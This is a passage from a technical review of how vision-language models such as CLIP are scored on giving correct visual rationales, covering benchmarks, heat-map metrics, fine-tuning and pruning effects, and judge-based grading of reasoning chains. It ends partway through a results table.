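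### The doubly right rule

In Mao and colleagues' "doubly right" benchmark, CLIP has to rank far more than four options. There is a sentence for every pairing of a category with a reason, which makes 630 (10 × 63) for CIFAR-10+ and 5.81 million (1,000 × 5,810) for ImageNet+. CLIP isn't given an answer, so it can't use word overlap with one to choose a reason.

The five nearest sentences determine both the category and whether the rationale is correct. The category is the one that most of them name, and the rationale is correct if any of them contains the recorded reason. Suppose the recorded reason for a picture of a castle is "a moat". Four of the five sentences say "castle" and give absurd reasons, while the fifth says "palace because there is a moat". Under the rule as Mao and colleagues state it, this counts as RR, although no sentence gave the right reason for the right category.

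Even with this leniency, CLIP did badly. The table shows results for the largest CLIP version in Mao and colleagues' comparison. "Five random picks" is the chance that five different reasons drawn at random from the list include the recorded one. The last column shows what RR would be if getting the category right were independent of getting the rationale right.

| Dataset | Listed reasons | Five random picks | Category right | Rationale right | RR | RR if independent |
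|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10+ | 63 | 7.9% | 87.1% | 49.6% | 42.57% | 43.2% |
| Food101+ | 435 | 1.1% | 75.8% | 10.0% | 5.73% | 7.6% |
| Caltech101+ | 516 | 1.0% | 72.5% | 12.0% | 5.99% | 8.7% |
| CIFAR-100+ | 540 | 0.9% | 70.1% | 14.2% | 6.43% | 9.9% |
| SUN+ | 2,170 | 0.2% | 25.2% | 12.2% | 0.94% | 3.1% |
| ImageNet+ | 5,810 | 0.09% | 50.7% | 5.1% | 0.72% | 2.6% |

RR, which is accuracy times PT, is 59 times lower on ImageNet+ than on CIFAR-10+. Accuracy dropped from 87.1% to 50.7%, a factor of 1.7, while PT dropped from 48.9% to 1.4%, a factor of 34, so nearly all of the fall comes from the rationales. But the list of reasons is also 92 times as long, which makes random picks 92 times less likely to succeed. Compared with random picks, CLIP did better on the long list, with rationale accuracy about 59 times the chance level on ImageNet+ and 6 times on CIFAR-10+.

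The top five out of 63 is the top 8% of the list. An equally lenient rule for ImageNet+ would accept the top 461. As it stands, a reason that CLIP ranks 50th, ahead of 99% of the list, counts as wrong. The longer list could therefore account for the whole fall in PT, and the scores are no evidence that CLIP's reasons are worse for ImageNet's categories than for CIFAR-10's. Scoring the same pictures with lists of different lengths would show how much of the fall the list causes, but Mao and colleagues don't report such a test. Random picking is also an easy baseline to beat, since a program that knew the category could name reasons from that category's short list.

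A long list also contains more ways of saying the same thing. For a picture of a volcano, CLIP's top three reasons were "lush, green vegetation", "lush vegetation" and "dense green canopy", so one idea took up three of the five places. Word matching scores "red or pink color" as an error if the recorded reason is "a deep red color". But differences in wording explain only some of the errors. CLIP also gave long ears as the reason a picture showed a frog, and rows of seats facing the center of the floor as the reason a picture showed an ice shelf.

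The table also shows that on all six datasets, RR is below the level expected if right categories and right rationales were independent, so a prediction with the right category was less likely to have the right rationale than one with a wrong category. On SUN+, a collection of scenes such as yards, the right rationale came with a wrong category 12 times as often as with the right one. The scoring rule is a likely cause, because it uses a single ranking of sentences for both the category and the rationale. If the reason contributes most to a sentence's similarity, the five nearest sentences may share the right reason but name five different categories, and the vote on the category fails. If the category contributes most, the five sentences may agree on the category but give poor reasons.

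Larger versions of CLIP have mostly improved at predicting categories. Between the smallest and largest versions compared, accuracy on ImageNet+ rose by 9.7 points, but only 0.1 of those points came from right labels with right reasons (RR), and the rest came from right labels with wrong reasons.

### The why prompt

Mao and colleagues then trained CLIP to give the listed reasons. CLIP's image encoder turns the patches of an image into a sequence of vectors, and they added a few extra vectors, called the "why prompt", to that sequence. Training follows CLIP's original method, with the recorded category and reason as each picture's text, but adjusts only the extra vectors. Three vectors were enough for the four smaller datasets, while SUN+ needed 100. For ImageNet+, they added 30 vectors at each of the encoder's 12 layers. They trained on 80% of the pictures and tested on the other 20%.

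| Dataset | RR, CLIP | RR, why prompt | Category right, CLIP | Category right, why prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10+ | 42.57% | 70.82% | 87.1% | 89.1% |
| CIFAR-100+ | 6.43% | 22.27% | 70.1% | 66.9% |
| Food101+ | 5.73% | 25.25% | 75.8% | 77.1% |
| Caltech101+ | 5.99% | 23.64% | 72.5% | 76.1% |
| SUN+ | 0.94% | 6.70% | 25.2% | 15.0% |
| ImageNet+ | 0.68% | 3.63% | 43.4% | 25.3% |

RR rose on every dataset, by up to 28 points. On SUN+, however, the share of right labels fell from 25.2% to 15.0%, because RR rose only from 0.94% to 6.70% while RW fell from 24.27% to 8.29%. PT rose from 3.7% to 44.7%, but much of that rise came from losing right labels that had wrong reasons. WR more than doubled, from 11.2% to 23.8%, which would fit a ranking in which the reason now outweighs the category.

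Mao and colleagues say the prompt maintains accuracy, citing CLIP's scores on the original ImageNet pictures, which were 59.16% without the prompt and 59.20% with it. This can be consistent with the fall on ImageNet+, because the standard ImageNet test uses only the 1,000 categories, while on ImageNet+ the category comes from a vote among sentences that also contain reasons. The prompt may have preserved CLIP's ability to recognise objects but made it worse at naming the category and a reason together. Mao and colleagues report no such check for SUN, so the loss there could be a side effect of the vote or a real loss of recognition.

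The ImageNet+ figures in the table also need caution because the four outcomes should add up to 100%, but Mao and colleagues' figures for the why prompt (3.63, 21.70, 7.66 and 25.34) add up to only 58.33%. If the mistake is in WW alone, its correct value is 67.01%, not 25.34%. Some of their results for prompts tested on a new dataset have the same problem. One set of four adds up to 120.64%. Another adds up to 86.07% and repeats three numbers from the CIFAR-100+ results, which suggests a copying error.

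It is also unclear which model they tested. The comparison of existing models lists the baseline for the five smaller datasets as CLIP-L/14 ("large"), but the why-prompt results list identical baseline numbers under CLIP-H/14 ("huge"). This doesn't affect the comparison between prompt and no prompt, provided both columns come from the same model, but anyone trying to reproduce the figures has to guess which model to use.

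Part of the gain seems specific to the training data. The training and test pictures come from the same searches and share the same reasons, so the prompt can learn which reasons belong to which category. Training on Food101+ raised RR on food pictures by 19.5 points, while training on CIFAR-100+, Caltech101+, SUN+ or ImageNet+ raised it by only 1.6 to 3.2 points. Other transfers worked better. For example, a prompt trained on ImageNet+ raised RR on Caltech101+ from 4.51% to 16.71%, though general collections like these probably share more categories.

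Mao and colleagues also asked for a reason behind the reason. For example, the picture shows a dog because it has four legs, and these are a dog's legs because they are furry. On the CIFAR-10+ categories, CLIP got the category and both reasons right in 0.05% of cases before training and 26.19% after. Some of the trained model's deeper reasons were still odd, such as that the ears belong to a dog because they are wet.

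### Reason first, category second

Rasekh, Kazemi Ranjbar and colleagues (2024), in *ECOR*, argued that the why prompt lost accuracy because it handles the relation between reason and category badly. Their model is meant to find the reason in the image first and then use it to identify the category:

P(c, r | I) = P(r | I) × P(c | r, I)

Here I is the image, r the reason and c the category. They reject the opposite order, P(c | I) × P(r | c, I), because reasons should help to find the category and not the other way round. But both products equal the same joint probability, P(r, c | I), so the order can matter only through how a model estimates each factor.

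ECOR estimates P(r | I) from CLIP's similarity between the image and "There is r in the photo", and P(c | r, I) from its similarity to "This is a photo of c because there is r". It then multiplies the two and ranks the pairs. For the second factor, Rasekh and colleagues apply the softmax over all combinations of categories and reasons. A true conditional probability would compare the categories for one fixed reason. Because the softmax here divides every pair by the same total, multiplying the two factors produces the same ranking as adding the two similarities:

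score(c, r) = sim(I, "There is r in the photo") + sim(I, "This is a photo of c because there is r")

The second term is the score used in the why prompt. ECOR adds a separate term for whether the reason is visible, and trains the extra vectors for both. It never chooses a reason first and then a category.

In a later paper, Rasekh and colleagues criticised this method themselves. They argued that CLIP doesn't understand "because" well enough to base the category on the reason. As a test, they computed

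P(c | x) P(r | c, x) / (P(r | x) P(c | r, x))

for the recorded category and reason of each image x. By Bayes' rule this ratio has to be 1. With the "because" sentences, and with the softmax set to spread probability most evenly, it was 5.68 on their version of CIFAR-10+, 4.76 on CIFAR-100+, 4.46 on Food101+ and 4.34 on SUN+.

These values almost exactly match the number of listed reasons per category in the four datasets (5.6, 4.7, 4.4 and 4.3), so they probably have little to do with the word "because". A softmax over all category-reason pairs would produce this match. When it spreads probability evenly over C categories and R reasons, P(c | x) is about 1/C, P(r | x) is about 1/R, and both conditional terms are about 1/(C × R), so the ratio is about R/C. The test does detect that the scores aren't proper conditional probabilities, but this result doesn't show whether CLIP is also insensitive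 to "because".

ECOR scored higher than the why prompt on five of the six datasets. On SUN+, RR rose from 6.70% to 17.01%, and the share of right labels rose to 40.3%, above CLIP's original 25.2%. On ImageNet+, RR rose from 3.63% to 8.87%, although Rasekh and colleagues took the 3.63% from the row that doesn't add up. The exception was CIFAR-10+, where ECOR scored 65.69% and the why prompt scored 70.82%.

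They also tested a version that predicts the category and the reason separately, each from its own sentence, so that the reason has no influence on the category. By their own definition, such a model isn't explainable. Yet it beat ECOR on the four smaller datasets:

| Dataset | RR, ECOR | RR, separate predictions |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10+ | 65.69% | 68.86% |
| CIFAR-100+ | 29.49% | 35.39% |
| Food101+ | 30.25% | 36.81% |
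| Caltech101+ | 27.24% | 34.21% |
| SUN+ | 17.01% | 14.52% |
| ImageNet+ | 8.87% | 1.17% |

Rasekh and colleagues' explanation is that small datasets have few enough categories and reasons for a model to predict the two independently, while on large ones the reason is a useful hint. If so, a link between reason and category raises RR only where it helps the model match the list. On the four smaller datasets, anyone choosing by RR would pick the model that names the object without using its stated reason.

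## Scoring a rationale by where the model looks

A model that has recognised a peacock can name its crest without having looked at it, and word matching gives the same score either way. Scoring by region is stricter because it requires the evidence for "crest" to lie on the pixels that show the crest.

Vision-language models sometimes answer without the evidence. In *Seeing without Looking* (2026), researchers removed the object that each question was about from the image, and the models often remained confident that it was there, based on the rest of the scene. Where a model looks matters even more when a machine acts on its prediction. *Toward Low-Latency Vision-Language Models with Doubly-Correct Predictions in Egocentric Visual Understanding* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that has to hand over a wrench. If its vision model correctly predicts "pass wrench" but bases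 this on background texture, the robot may grasp empty space.

### Comparing each reason with a part of the object

Li and colleagues draw a separate heat map for each reason, such as "pointed beak". To compare the map with a mask, they keep only the pixels whose value is above

τ = μ + σ

where μ is the mean of the map's values and σ is their standard deviation. If the values followed a bell curve, about 16% of the pixels would remain. The score is the intersection over union (IoU) of the remaining region R and the part's mask M:

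IoU = |R ∩ M| / |R ∪ M|

Suppose a beak covers 100 pixels and the map keeps 400, of which 80 are on the beak. The IoU is 80 / (400 + 100 − 80) = 19%. The map covers most of the beak but scores low because it also covers 320 pixels outside it.

The main test uses CUB-Part, which has masks for six parts of the birds in CUB. Li and colleagues compared the original CLIP with two versions that they trained further on ImageNet, using GPT-4's reasons as additional text. They trained one version in the ordinary way and the other with their own method, which also constrains the heat maps.

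| IoU (%) | Head | Beak | Tail | Wings | Eyes | Torso | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 16.6 | 3.1 | 9.9 | 25.5 | 3.3 | 28.0 | 14.4 |
| Ordinary further training | 13.5 | 3.3 | 5.8 | 22.9 | 2.1 | 25.5 | 12.1 |
| Li and colleagues' method | 25.3 | 10.1 | 12.7 | 32.6 | 15.7 | 35.2 | 21.9 |

Ordinary training made the average worse even though the model was given the reasons as text. The results were similar on PartImageNet, which covers 13 kinds of parts across animals, vehicles and other objects. CLIP scored 5.2%, ordinary training 4.5% and the new method 11.2%.

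These numbers are low partly because the parts are small. This version of CLIP divides a 224 × 224 pixel image into 49 patches of 32 × 32 pixels. An eye that covers 100 pixels takes up about a tenth of one patch, so a map that picked out the right patch would have an IoU of about 10%. Smoothing the map can change its outline but doesn't add detail.

Size may also explain which parts CLIP does best on. Li and colleagues observed that CLIP's map for a reason typically highlights the entire object, and *DEAL* (Li, Ma and Peng, 2024) had already described such maps as "entangled and mislocalized". If a map covers exactly the whole bird, its IoU with a part is the part's share of the bird's area. The torso would then score high and the eyes and beak low, which is what the table shows for CLIP. Much of CLIP's 14.4% could therefore come from maps that don't distinguish between parts. Li and colleagues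 don't report the score of a whole-bird map, which would be a useful baseline. Their own method's results are harder to explain this way, because its largest relative gains were on the eyes (from 3.3% to 15.7%) and the beak (from 3.1% to 10.1%).

The threshold also prevents the score from showing when a model has found no beak. It is relative to each map's own values, so nearly every map has some pixels above it, however weakly the model responds to the phrase.

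Li and colleagues' second score measures whether the maps for different reasons are distinct. They call it disentanglability:

disentanglability = 1 − |⟨m, m′⟩|

Here m and m′ are the heat maps of two reasons, written as vectors and presumably scaled to length 1. Two identical maps score 0, and two maps with no overlap score 1. The average score over nine datasets was 0.420 for CLIP, 0.374 for ordinary further training and 0.785 for the new method.

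This score needs no masks, so it works on any dataset, but it doesn't measure whether a map is in the right place. If the maps for a bird's beak and tail fell on two different clouds, they would still get a perfect 1. Correct maps can also score below 1. GPT-4's tree for the robin gives the tail two attributes, gray and long. If "gray tail" and "long tail" count as separate reasons, their correct regions are the same, so correct maps would score 0 on that pair. The maps for the eyes and head should also overlap, because eyes are part of the head. If an eye takes up a sixteenth of the head, correct maps would score 0.75.

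The rise to 0.785 is also close to what Li and colleagues trained the model to do. Their method adds two conditions to CLIP's usual training. For each reason, it adds up the vectors of the patches that respond most strongly. The totals for two reasons of the same category must lie at least a set distance apart, which is impossible if both reasons select the same patches. The sum over all the category's reasons must also stay close to the vector for the category's name, which keeps the selected patches relevant. (In the published formula for the combined objective, the distance between reasons has a plus sign in a quantity that training minimises. With a positive weight, this would pull the reasons together, so it is probably a misprint.)

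The IoU scores are better evidence because the training used no part masks. They also show that both conditions are necessary. Without the first condition, the average IoU on CUB-Part was 11.5%, below that of the original CLIP. Without the second, it was 8.6%, and accuracy at naming the bird species fell from 56.0% to 25.8%. A model can easily keep its maps separate by spreading them over irrelevant regions.

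Teaching a model to state where things are seems to be no substitute for training the maps themselves. In Chen and colleagues' tests on VIGOR, chat models with this training scored only 0.2 points higher in average precision, which measures how well a model's attention matches the masks.

### How much of the heat map falls on the object

Wang and colleagues ask a simpler question, which is whether the evidence lies on the object or on the background. They use relevant mass accuracy (RMA), the share of the heat map's total value that falls inside the reference region:

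RMA = Σ(H ⊙ M) / ΣH

H is the heat map, M is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies them pixel by pixel. Every pixel counts in proportion to its value, so the map doesn't need to be cut at a threshold first.

They explain their preference for RMA over IoU with two maps of the same bird photograph, from two models that both named the bird correctly. One map covers the whole body, and the other concentrates on the head. The body map has an IoU of 65.5% with the bird's outline and the head map only 36.2%, but the head map scores slightly higher on RMA, at 56.8% to 53.1%. The head distinguishes many species, so it would be odd to mark a model down for relying on it. IoU is suitable for testing whether a map outlines the bird, which a classifier doesn't need to do.

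Both maps pass Wang and colleagues' threshold of 50%, but not by much. Although they describe both maps as having low responses to the background, more than 40% of each map's value lies outside the bird. A background has many pixels, and faint values add up. If the object covers a share a of the picture, and its pixels have k times the average value of those outside it, then

RMA = ak / (ak + 1 − a)

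A flat map has k = 1, so its RMA is simply a. An object that fills more than half the picture therefore passes even if the map contains no information, while one that fills a tenth of the picture passes only if its pixels are at least nine times as strong as the rest. Comparing datasets is therefore risky. Before any further training, the average PT of the four models in Wang and colleagues' study was 94% on dogs and 33% on birds. The gap may partly reflect how much of the picture the reference covers, especially since the references are boxes for dogs and exact outlines for birds.

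### The effect of fine-tuning

Wang and colleagues mainly studied what happens to a model's evidence during fine-tuning, which is further training on a particular task. They tested two versions of CLIP and two Salesforce models, ALBEF and BLIP, on ImageNet, Caltech-101, Stanford Dogs and CUB, giving 16 combinations of model and dataset. To draw the heat maps, they combined each model's attention with its gradient, a measure of how much a small change in attention would change the category's score.

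The experiment compares the model before fine-tuning with three kinds of fine-tuning. The lightest trains only a new final layer on top of the unchanged image encoder. Another continues CLIP's original training method, using images and matching sentences. Full fine-tuning trains the encoder and the new final layer together.

| Average over 16 combinations | Accuracy | PT | IR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 53.7% | 71.3% | 56.7% |
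| Final layer only | 72.5% | 64.8% | 75.7% |
| CLIP-style training | 81.0% | 68.0% | 81.7% |
| Full fine-tuning | 81.6% | 67.0% | 83.5% |

Accuracy and IR rose sharply while PT fell. Wang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning makes models more likely to be right for the wrong reasons, but also more likely to be right when their evidence is valid. They attribute the fall in PT to shortcuts, because the usual training objective rewards the right label regardless of the evidence.

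The result for the final layer fits this explanation. PT fell the most even though the encoder was frozen and so extracted the same features from each picture as before. The new layer may have learned to give more weight to background features that the encoder already extracted.

However, none of the experiments tests the shortcut explanation directly. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the comparison on pictures altered by noise, frost, compression or changes in brightness. But those alterations don't separate objects from their usual backgrounds, such as a cow from grass, as a direct test would have to.

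However, full fine-tuning raised PT in three of the 16 combinations. Wang and colleagues suggest that ALBEF and BLIP started with little knowledge of bird species (their initial accuracy was 12.4% and 16.9%) and gained it through training. This could explain why BLIP's PT on CUB rose slightly, from 23.9% to 25.9%. But ALBEF's PT on CUB fell by half under full fine-tuning, and the other two rises were in a CLIP model that started with much higher accuracy. Its PT rose from 30.6% to 55.4% on CUB and from 73.4% to 80.0% on Caltech-101. Caltech-101 accounts for about 70% of the average fall in PT, while the four models' average PT on CUB hardly changed.

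#### Did the models look elsewhere?

A fall in PT doesn't necessarily mean that the maps moved off the object. Both accuracy × PT and rationale accuracy × IR equal the share of pictures for which everything is right (RR), so

rationale accuracy = accuracy × PT / IR

Applied to each of the 16 combinations and then averaged, this gives a rationale accuracy of 67.6% before full fine-tuning and 65.8% after it. In eight of the combinations it rose. The same published figures also yield all four outcomes:

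| Average over 16 combinations | RR | RW | WR | WW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 39.1% | 14.6% | 28.5% | 17.8% |
| Full fine-tuning | 54.6% | 27.0% | 11.2% | 7.1% |

As Wang and colleagues say, the share of pictures with a right prediction but a wrong rationale nearly doubled. But the share with both wrong fell by almost as much. This would happen if the map was already off the object in many pictures and fine-tuning corrected only the label. PT would then fall even if no map had moved, because it would now include harder pictures that the original model got wrong.

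Averages can hide changes in individual pictures, so some maps may well have moved. Wang and colleagues show examples that all the versions classified correctly but where the fine-tuned models respond more to the background. In a picture of a hat, for instance, the response spreads to the wearer's body. Calculating PT only on pictures that a model got right both before and after training would show how common this is, but they don't report that figure.

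The rise in IR needs a similar correction. When a prediction is wrong, the map still shows the support for the right category rather than for the one the model chose, so IR can't measure how well a model uses the evidence behind its own prediction.

IR mostly follows accuracy. Average IR was 2.9 points above average accuracy before fine-tuning and 1.9 points above it after full fine-tuning. On Caltech-101, all four fully fine-tuned models had an IR below their accuracy, so they were slightly less likely to be right on pictures with valid evidence than on pictures in general.

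The choice of heat map also affects the size of the results, though not their direction. One CLIP model's PT on ImageNet fell from 89.4% to 86.3% with the usual map, and from 74.8% to 65.8% with a map based on the gradient alone.

#### Background as useful evidence

In *FVG-PT*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a lighter kind of fine-tuning that adjusts only a few added vectors. On pictures where CLIP and the tuned model disagreed, they found that the heat map for a misclassified picture often shifted from the main object to the background. Better models tended to show less of this shift. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, found more attention to the background among right answers as accuracy rose. Both findings can hold, because the background can help a model classify a typical picture but mislead it on an unusual one.

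Li, Wang and colleagues also warn against too much attention to the object. Backgrounds contain common-sense information, and a model that ignores them may do worse on categories it wasn't trained on. Their method therefore tests whether the model classifies a cut-out of the object better than the whole picture. If it does, training pushes the model's attention towards the object. If not, the method gives the cut-out less weight. With RMA, by contrast, any use of the background lowers the score, even where a person would use the background too.

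### When and where in a video

In a video, when the evidence appears also matters. Wang, Du and colleagues studied first-person recordings of activities such as cooking, in which a model has to name the action. They chose the object the person is handling as the reference rationale. They rejected hands because hands look much the same whether they are cutting or washing, and verbs because annotators may call the same action "cut" or "peel".

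For the question of when, the model compares each frame with two sentences, such as "a video frame" and "a video frame containing soccer". For the question of where, it produces a heat map by Li and colleagues' method for frames that contain the object. Wang, Du and colleagues then calculate two versions of RMA and combine them:

RMA_p = Σ(H ⊙ M) / ΣH

RMA_r = Σ(H ⊙ M) / ΣM

RMA_f = (1 + β²) × RMA_p × RMA_r / (β² × RMA_p + RMA_r)

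RMA_p is the original score, which falls when the map extends onto the background. RMA_r is the map's average value on the object, so it falls when the map misses part of the object. RMA_r also depends on the map's scale, so all maps need a common one, such as 0 to 1. β controls the balance between RMA_p and RMA_r, and setting it to 1 would weight them equally.

Wang, Du and colleagues set β to 10, which strongly favours covering the object. They argue that missing a key object is a major cause of wrong predictions, while a little extra background often does no harm. They add that a person using the map to guide a robot's hand can ignore spillover, but may miss the grasp if the map doesn't mark the object.

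These are sensible reasons to favour coverage, but a β of 10 almost removes the penalty for spillover. A rationale counts as correct if RMA_f is at least 0.5. With values between 0 and 1, a map that gives the whole frame the maximum value has an RMA_r of 1. It then passes as long as RMA_p is at least

0.5 / 51 ≈ 0.01

so it passes whenever the object fills about 1% of the frame. The original RMA rule would reject the same map unless the object filled half the frame.

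In 2025, Wang and colleagues preferred RMA because a map of the bird's head alone could pass. Such a map would probably fail the new video rule because it leaves most of the bird unmarked. Qitong Wang is the first author of both papers, so the change reflects a different purpose rather than a dispute between research groups. A classifier may need only the head to name the species, but a robot needs the location of the whole object to pick it up.

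#### Smaller models

The video study tested pruning, which removes some of a model's weights to make it faster. After fine-tuning a video version of CLIP, Wang, Du and colleagues used four existing methods and one of their own to remove 20% to 30% of the image encoder's weights. The table shows results on kitchen videos with 20% of those weights removed. Of the existing methods, ECoFLaP best preserved accuracy.

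| | Not pruned | ECoFLaP | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb right | 38.1% | 23.2% | 35.9% |
| Noun right | 28.2% | 17.2% | 27.5% |
| PT, where | 27.2% | 32.0% | 28.6% |
| IR, where | 36.0% | 25.0% | 36.4% |
| RR, where | 9.4% | 7.0% | 9.7% |
| PT, when | 96.4% | 98.5% | 96.9% |
| IR, when | 41.6% | 25.2% | 39.7% |
| RR, when | 33.3% | 21.4% | 32.7% |

ECoFLaP largely preserved the model's ability to find the object. Rationale accuracy (RR divided by IR) rose from 26% to 28% for "where" and from 80% to 85% for "when". But the model predicted over a third fewer verbs and nouns correctly, so WR became more common.

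This separation is less surprising given that the test's heat map is for the name of the handled object, not for the action the model predicts. Finding a carrot and recognising that someone is peeling it are different tasks, and pruning can damage one without damaging the other. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) examines a similar gap between where chat models look and whether they answer correctly. Highlighting the relevant part of the image improved the average score of each of the eight models tested, which suggests that they don't always make full use of evidence already in the picture.

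ECoFLaP's PT for location rose by 4.8 points even though the share of videos with both the prediction and the location right fell. In an extreme case on the second dataset, Ego-Exo4D, which covers skilled activities, one of the simplest pruning methods cut accuracy from 58.8% to 3.3% but raised PT from 16.5% to 86.4%. The share of videos with both right fell from 10.0% to 1.1%.

Wang, Du and colleagues' own pruning method uses the model's heat maps to decide which weights to keep. Most pruning methods estimate a weight's importance from the signals that pass through it, and many of those signals come from the background. Theirs reduces the background's influence, especially when the object's name is similar in meaning to the predicted action.

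The method clearly preserved accuracy better than the existing methods, but it is less certain that it did so by preserving the link between evidence and prediction. When Wang, Du and colleagues removed only the heat maps, verb accuracy fell from 35.9% to 32.9%, and RR for timing fell from 32.7% to 28.6%. But RR for location was 9.8% without the heat maps and 9.7% with them. So the maps helped the model name actions, but didn't increase the share of videos in which it was right about both the action and the object's location. Using the maps without the adjustment for similar meaning brought almost no benefit, with a verb accuracy of 33.0%.

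### Tumors

Researchers have also applied this approach to medical images, where a wrong reason can be harmful and a region alone is often not enough. A model may outline a tumor without explaining why it looks like one, or give a written justification without showing where the evidence is. *Why Is There a Tumor?* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2025) aims to provide both the region and the reason. The team assembled 180,000 examples, each with an image, a mask and a written rationale, and expert radiologists evaluated their quality. According to a plain-language summary of the paper, the motive was that doctors are reluctant to trust a result without a reason.

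The training uses the same idea as Li and colleagues' work on birds and other objects. It separates the clinical concepts and ties each to a place in the scan, without masks for the individual concepts. Ma and colleagues report that their model detects and outlines tumors better than existing models.

Separating the concepts may be harder to justify for tumors than for birds. A beak and a tail are in different places, but an irregular shape and an uneven texture can both describe a whole tumor. Pushing their maps apart could then move one map away from the real evidence for its concept. To check for this, researchers would need annotations of which pixels support each concept, and few medical datasets have them.

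Artificial images are one way to address the shortage. *FunnyNodules* (Gallée, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes a generator of simplified medical images in which adjustable parameters control the attributes. Its users therefore know which attributes determine the diagnosis and can check whether a model's attention falls on them. An artificial nodule is much simpler than a real tumor, though, so a model that passes this test could still rely on the wrong evidence in a hospital scan.

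## Scoring the explanations of models that write free text

A chat model that explains its answer writes several sentences, and each can make claims about objects, colors, positions or mood. Lee and colleagues asked such models whether a picture persuasively conveys a given message. For the message "Use an exercise ball to balance your body", one model cited the colorful, anatomically detailed figure sitting on a ball. A list of accepted reasons written in advance would not have included that one, and an equally good explanation could have cited the gray figure on a chair beside it.

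The main argument for checking each claim against the picture is that a true claim doesn't count as an error merely because no annotator thought of it. Checking single claims also shows where an explanation went wrong, which matters when later steps depend on a false claim. Judge models (language or vision-language models that grade another model's rationale) have made this affordable. Lee and colleagues estimate that their judge takes about two seconds and costs about 1.7 cents per rationale, compared with 60 cents for three people who spend a minute each.

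Researchers check a claim either by measuring where the model's attention falls when it processes a word, or by asking a judge whether the claim is true of the picture.

### Comparing attention with each concept's mask

Chen and colleagues measure attention in 26 open models with 1 to 38 billion parameters. They give the models each picture in VIGOR with a caption, written by GPT-5.4, that covers all the annotated concepts. If the caption mentions a belt, they average the attention from the word "belt" to each patch of the image over all the model's layers, stretch the result to the size of the picture, and compare it with the mask for the belt.

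They report two scores. *Pointing accuracy* is the share of concepts for which the pixel with the most attention lies inside the mask. *Average precision* (AP) uses the whole map. It ranks all pixels from most to least attention and computes

AP = Σ_k (R(k) − R(k−1)) × P(k)

where P(k) is the share of the top k pixels that lie inside the mask, and R(k) is the share of the mask that the top k pixels cover. Suppose a picture has ten pixels, two of which show the belt, and they rank first and fourth. P(k) is 1/1 at the first and 2/4 at the fourth, and each covers half the mask, so AP is 75%. Because AP depends only on the ranking, nobody has to choose a threshold for the map.

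The table gives the best score that any model reached for each kind of concept, next to the score of a random map.

| Kind of concept | AP, random | AP, best | Pointing, random | Pointing, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colors, edges | 4.0 | 39.6 | 3.9 | 48.9 |
| Textures, materials, shapes | 1.9 | 19.3 | 1.8 | 23.9 |
| Objects, parts | 5.0 | 36.9 | 4.9 | 46.6 |
| Actions, spatial relations | 17.7 | 34.2 | 17.3 | 40.8 |
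| Overall | 5.8 | 31.2 | 5.7 | 38.7 |

Even in the best model, the most-attended pixel fell outside the mask for most concepts. In Chen and colleagues' examples, attention for "belt" fell in the wrong place, attention for "mirror" covered only part of the mirror, and attention for "sitting" spread across the scene.

The rows are not directly comparable, because a random map scores about as much as the share of the picture that the masks cover, and masks for actions and relations are large. On AP, the best models got 37% of the way from random to perfect for colors and edges, 34% for objects and parts, 20% for actions and relations, and 18% for textures, materials and shapes. By this measure, actions are much closer to textures than to objects, although their raw scores are almost as high as those for objects.

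The overall figures are also lower than an average over all masks would be. Objects and parts account for 76% of VIGOR's masks, so the best model's four AP scores, weighted by number of masks, should average about 36, but the published figure is 31.2. That figure seems to give textures, materials and shapes much more weight than their 4% share of the masks.

Larger models were hardly better. In the InternVL3.5 family, AP was 28.8 with 2 billion parameters, 31.2 with 14 billion and 30.0 with 38 billion. The choice of layer seems to matter more. Attention matched the masks best in the middle-to-late layers, and the match got sharply worse towards the final layers. The main score averages all layers, so it would presumably be higher if it used only the best ones.

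Scores also depend on the method used to extract the map. With Grad-CAM, a gradient-based method, the top model's AP fell from 31.2 to 17.1, and a much smaller model came first. Chen and colleagues made attention their main measure because it agreed best with the masks. This agreement suggests that attention maps are plausible, but doesn't show that they are faithful. They acknowledge that a model may attend to a region without using it, and limit their claims to attention.

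#### What the captions leave out

GPT-5.4 wrote the captions for the main test, so the test doesn't score reasons that the tested models chose to state. Human raters gave the captions 4.86 out of 5 for accuracy, so nearly everything in them is true, and the tested models have no opportunity to make a false claim. But the test uses the same concepts for every model, so a model can't gain an edge by mentioning only easy things.

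The timing of the attention computation also limits what the score can show. A chat model generates each word from the picture and the words before it, but it computes the attention from "belt" only after "belt" is in the text. The map therefore shows what the model attends to when it processes the word, which may differ from what would have led it to write the word.

Chen and colleagues also let eight models write their own captions. Average AP was 38.8, compared with 27.9 on GPT-5.4's captions, and pointing accuracy was 47.8, compared with 35.0, presumably because models tend to mention things they can easily find. The models ranked similarly on both sets of captions, with a rank correlation of 0.86 for AP. But the test checks where a model looks only for concepts that have a mask in the picture, so if a model mentions a dog that isn't there, that claim isn't scored.

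Across 16 models, AP correlated at 0.70 with the average score on three tests of hallucination, the tendency to describe things that are not in the picture. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.9. Models from the same family are also not independent, and a generally better model may simply do better on both measures.

Training models to state where things are barely raised AP and improved pointing accuracy by at most 0.4 points. Chen and colleagues suggest that this training improves the locations a model reports without directly changing its attention. Averaging over all layers may also hide a change in a few of them.

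### Grading a reasoning chain step by step

Catching invented details requires comparing the text with the picture. In *Journey Before Destination*, Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025) used a judge model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, to do this for models that write a chain of reasoning before they answer. The judge first describes the picture, which is meant to anchor its later decisions. It then divides the chain into steps and labels each one as perception, which reports something in the picture, or reasoning, which draws a conclusion from earlier steps. Finally, it marks whether the picture supports each perception step. It doesn't mark reasoning steps this way, because a picture can't confirm an inference.

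The score is the share of perception steps that the picture doesn't support:

unfaithful perception rate = unsupported perception steps / all perception steps

Despite its name, this rate measures whether statements are true of the picture, not whether they are faithful in the sense of describing what produced the answer.

Uppaal and colleagues tested four 7-billion-parameter models, all trained from the same Qwen model, on multiple-choice tests of perception. They also tried to correct the models' chains of reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet looked for the first unsupported step, and the tested model had up to three attempts to rewrite it before continuing the chain.

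| Model and test | Unsupported steps, before | After correction | Right answers, before | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
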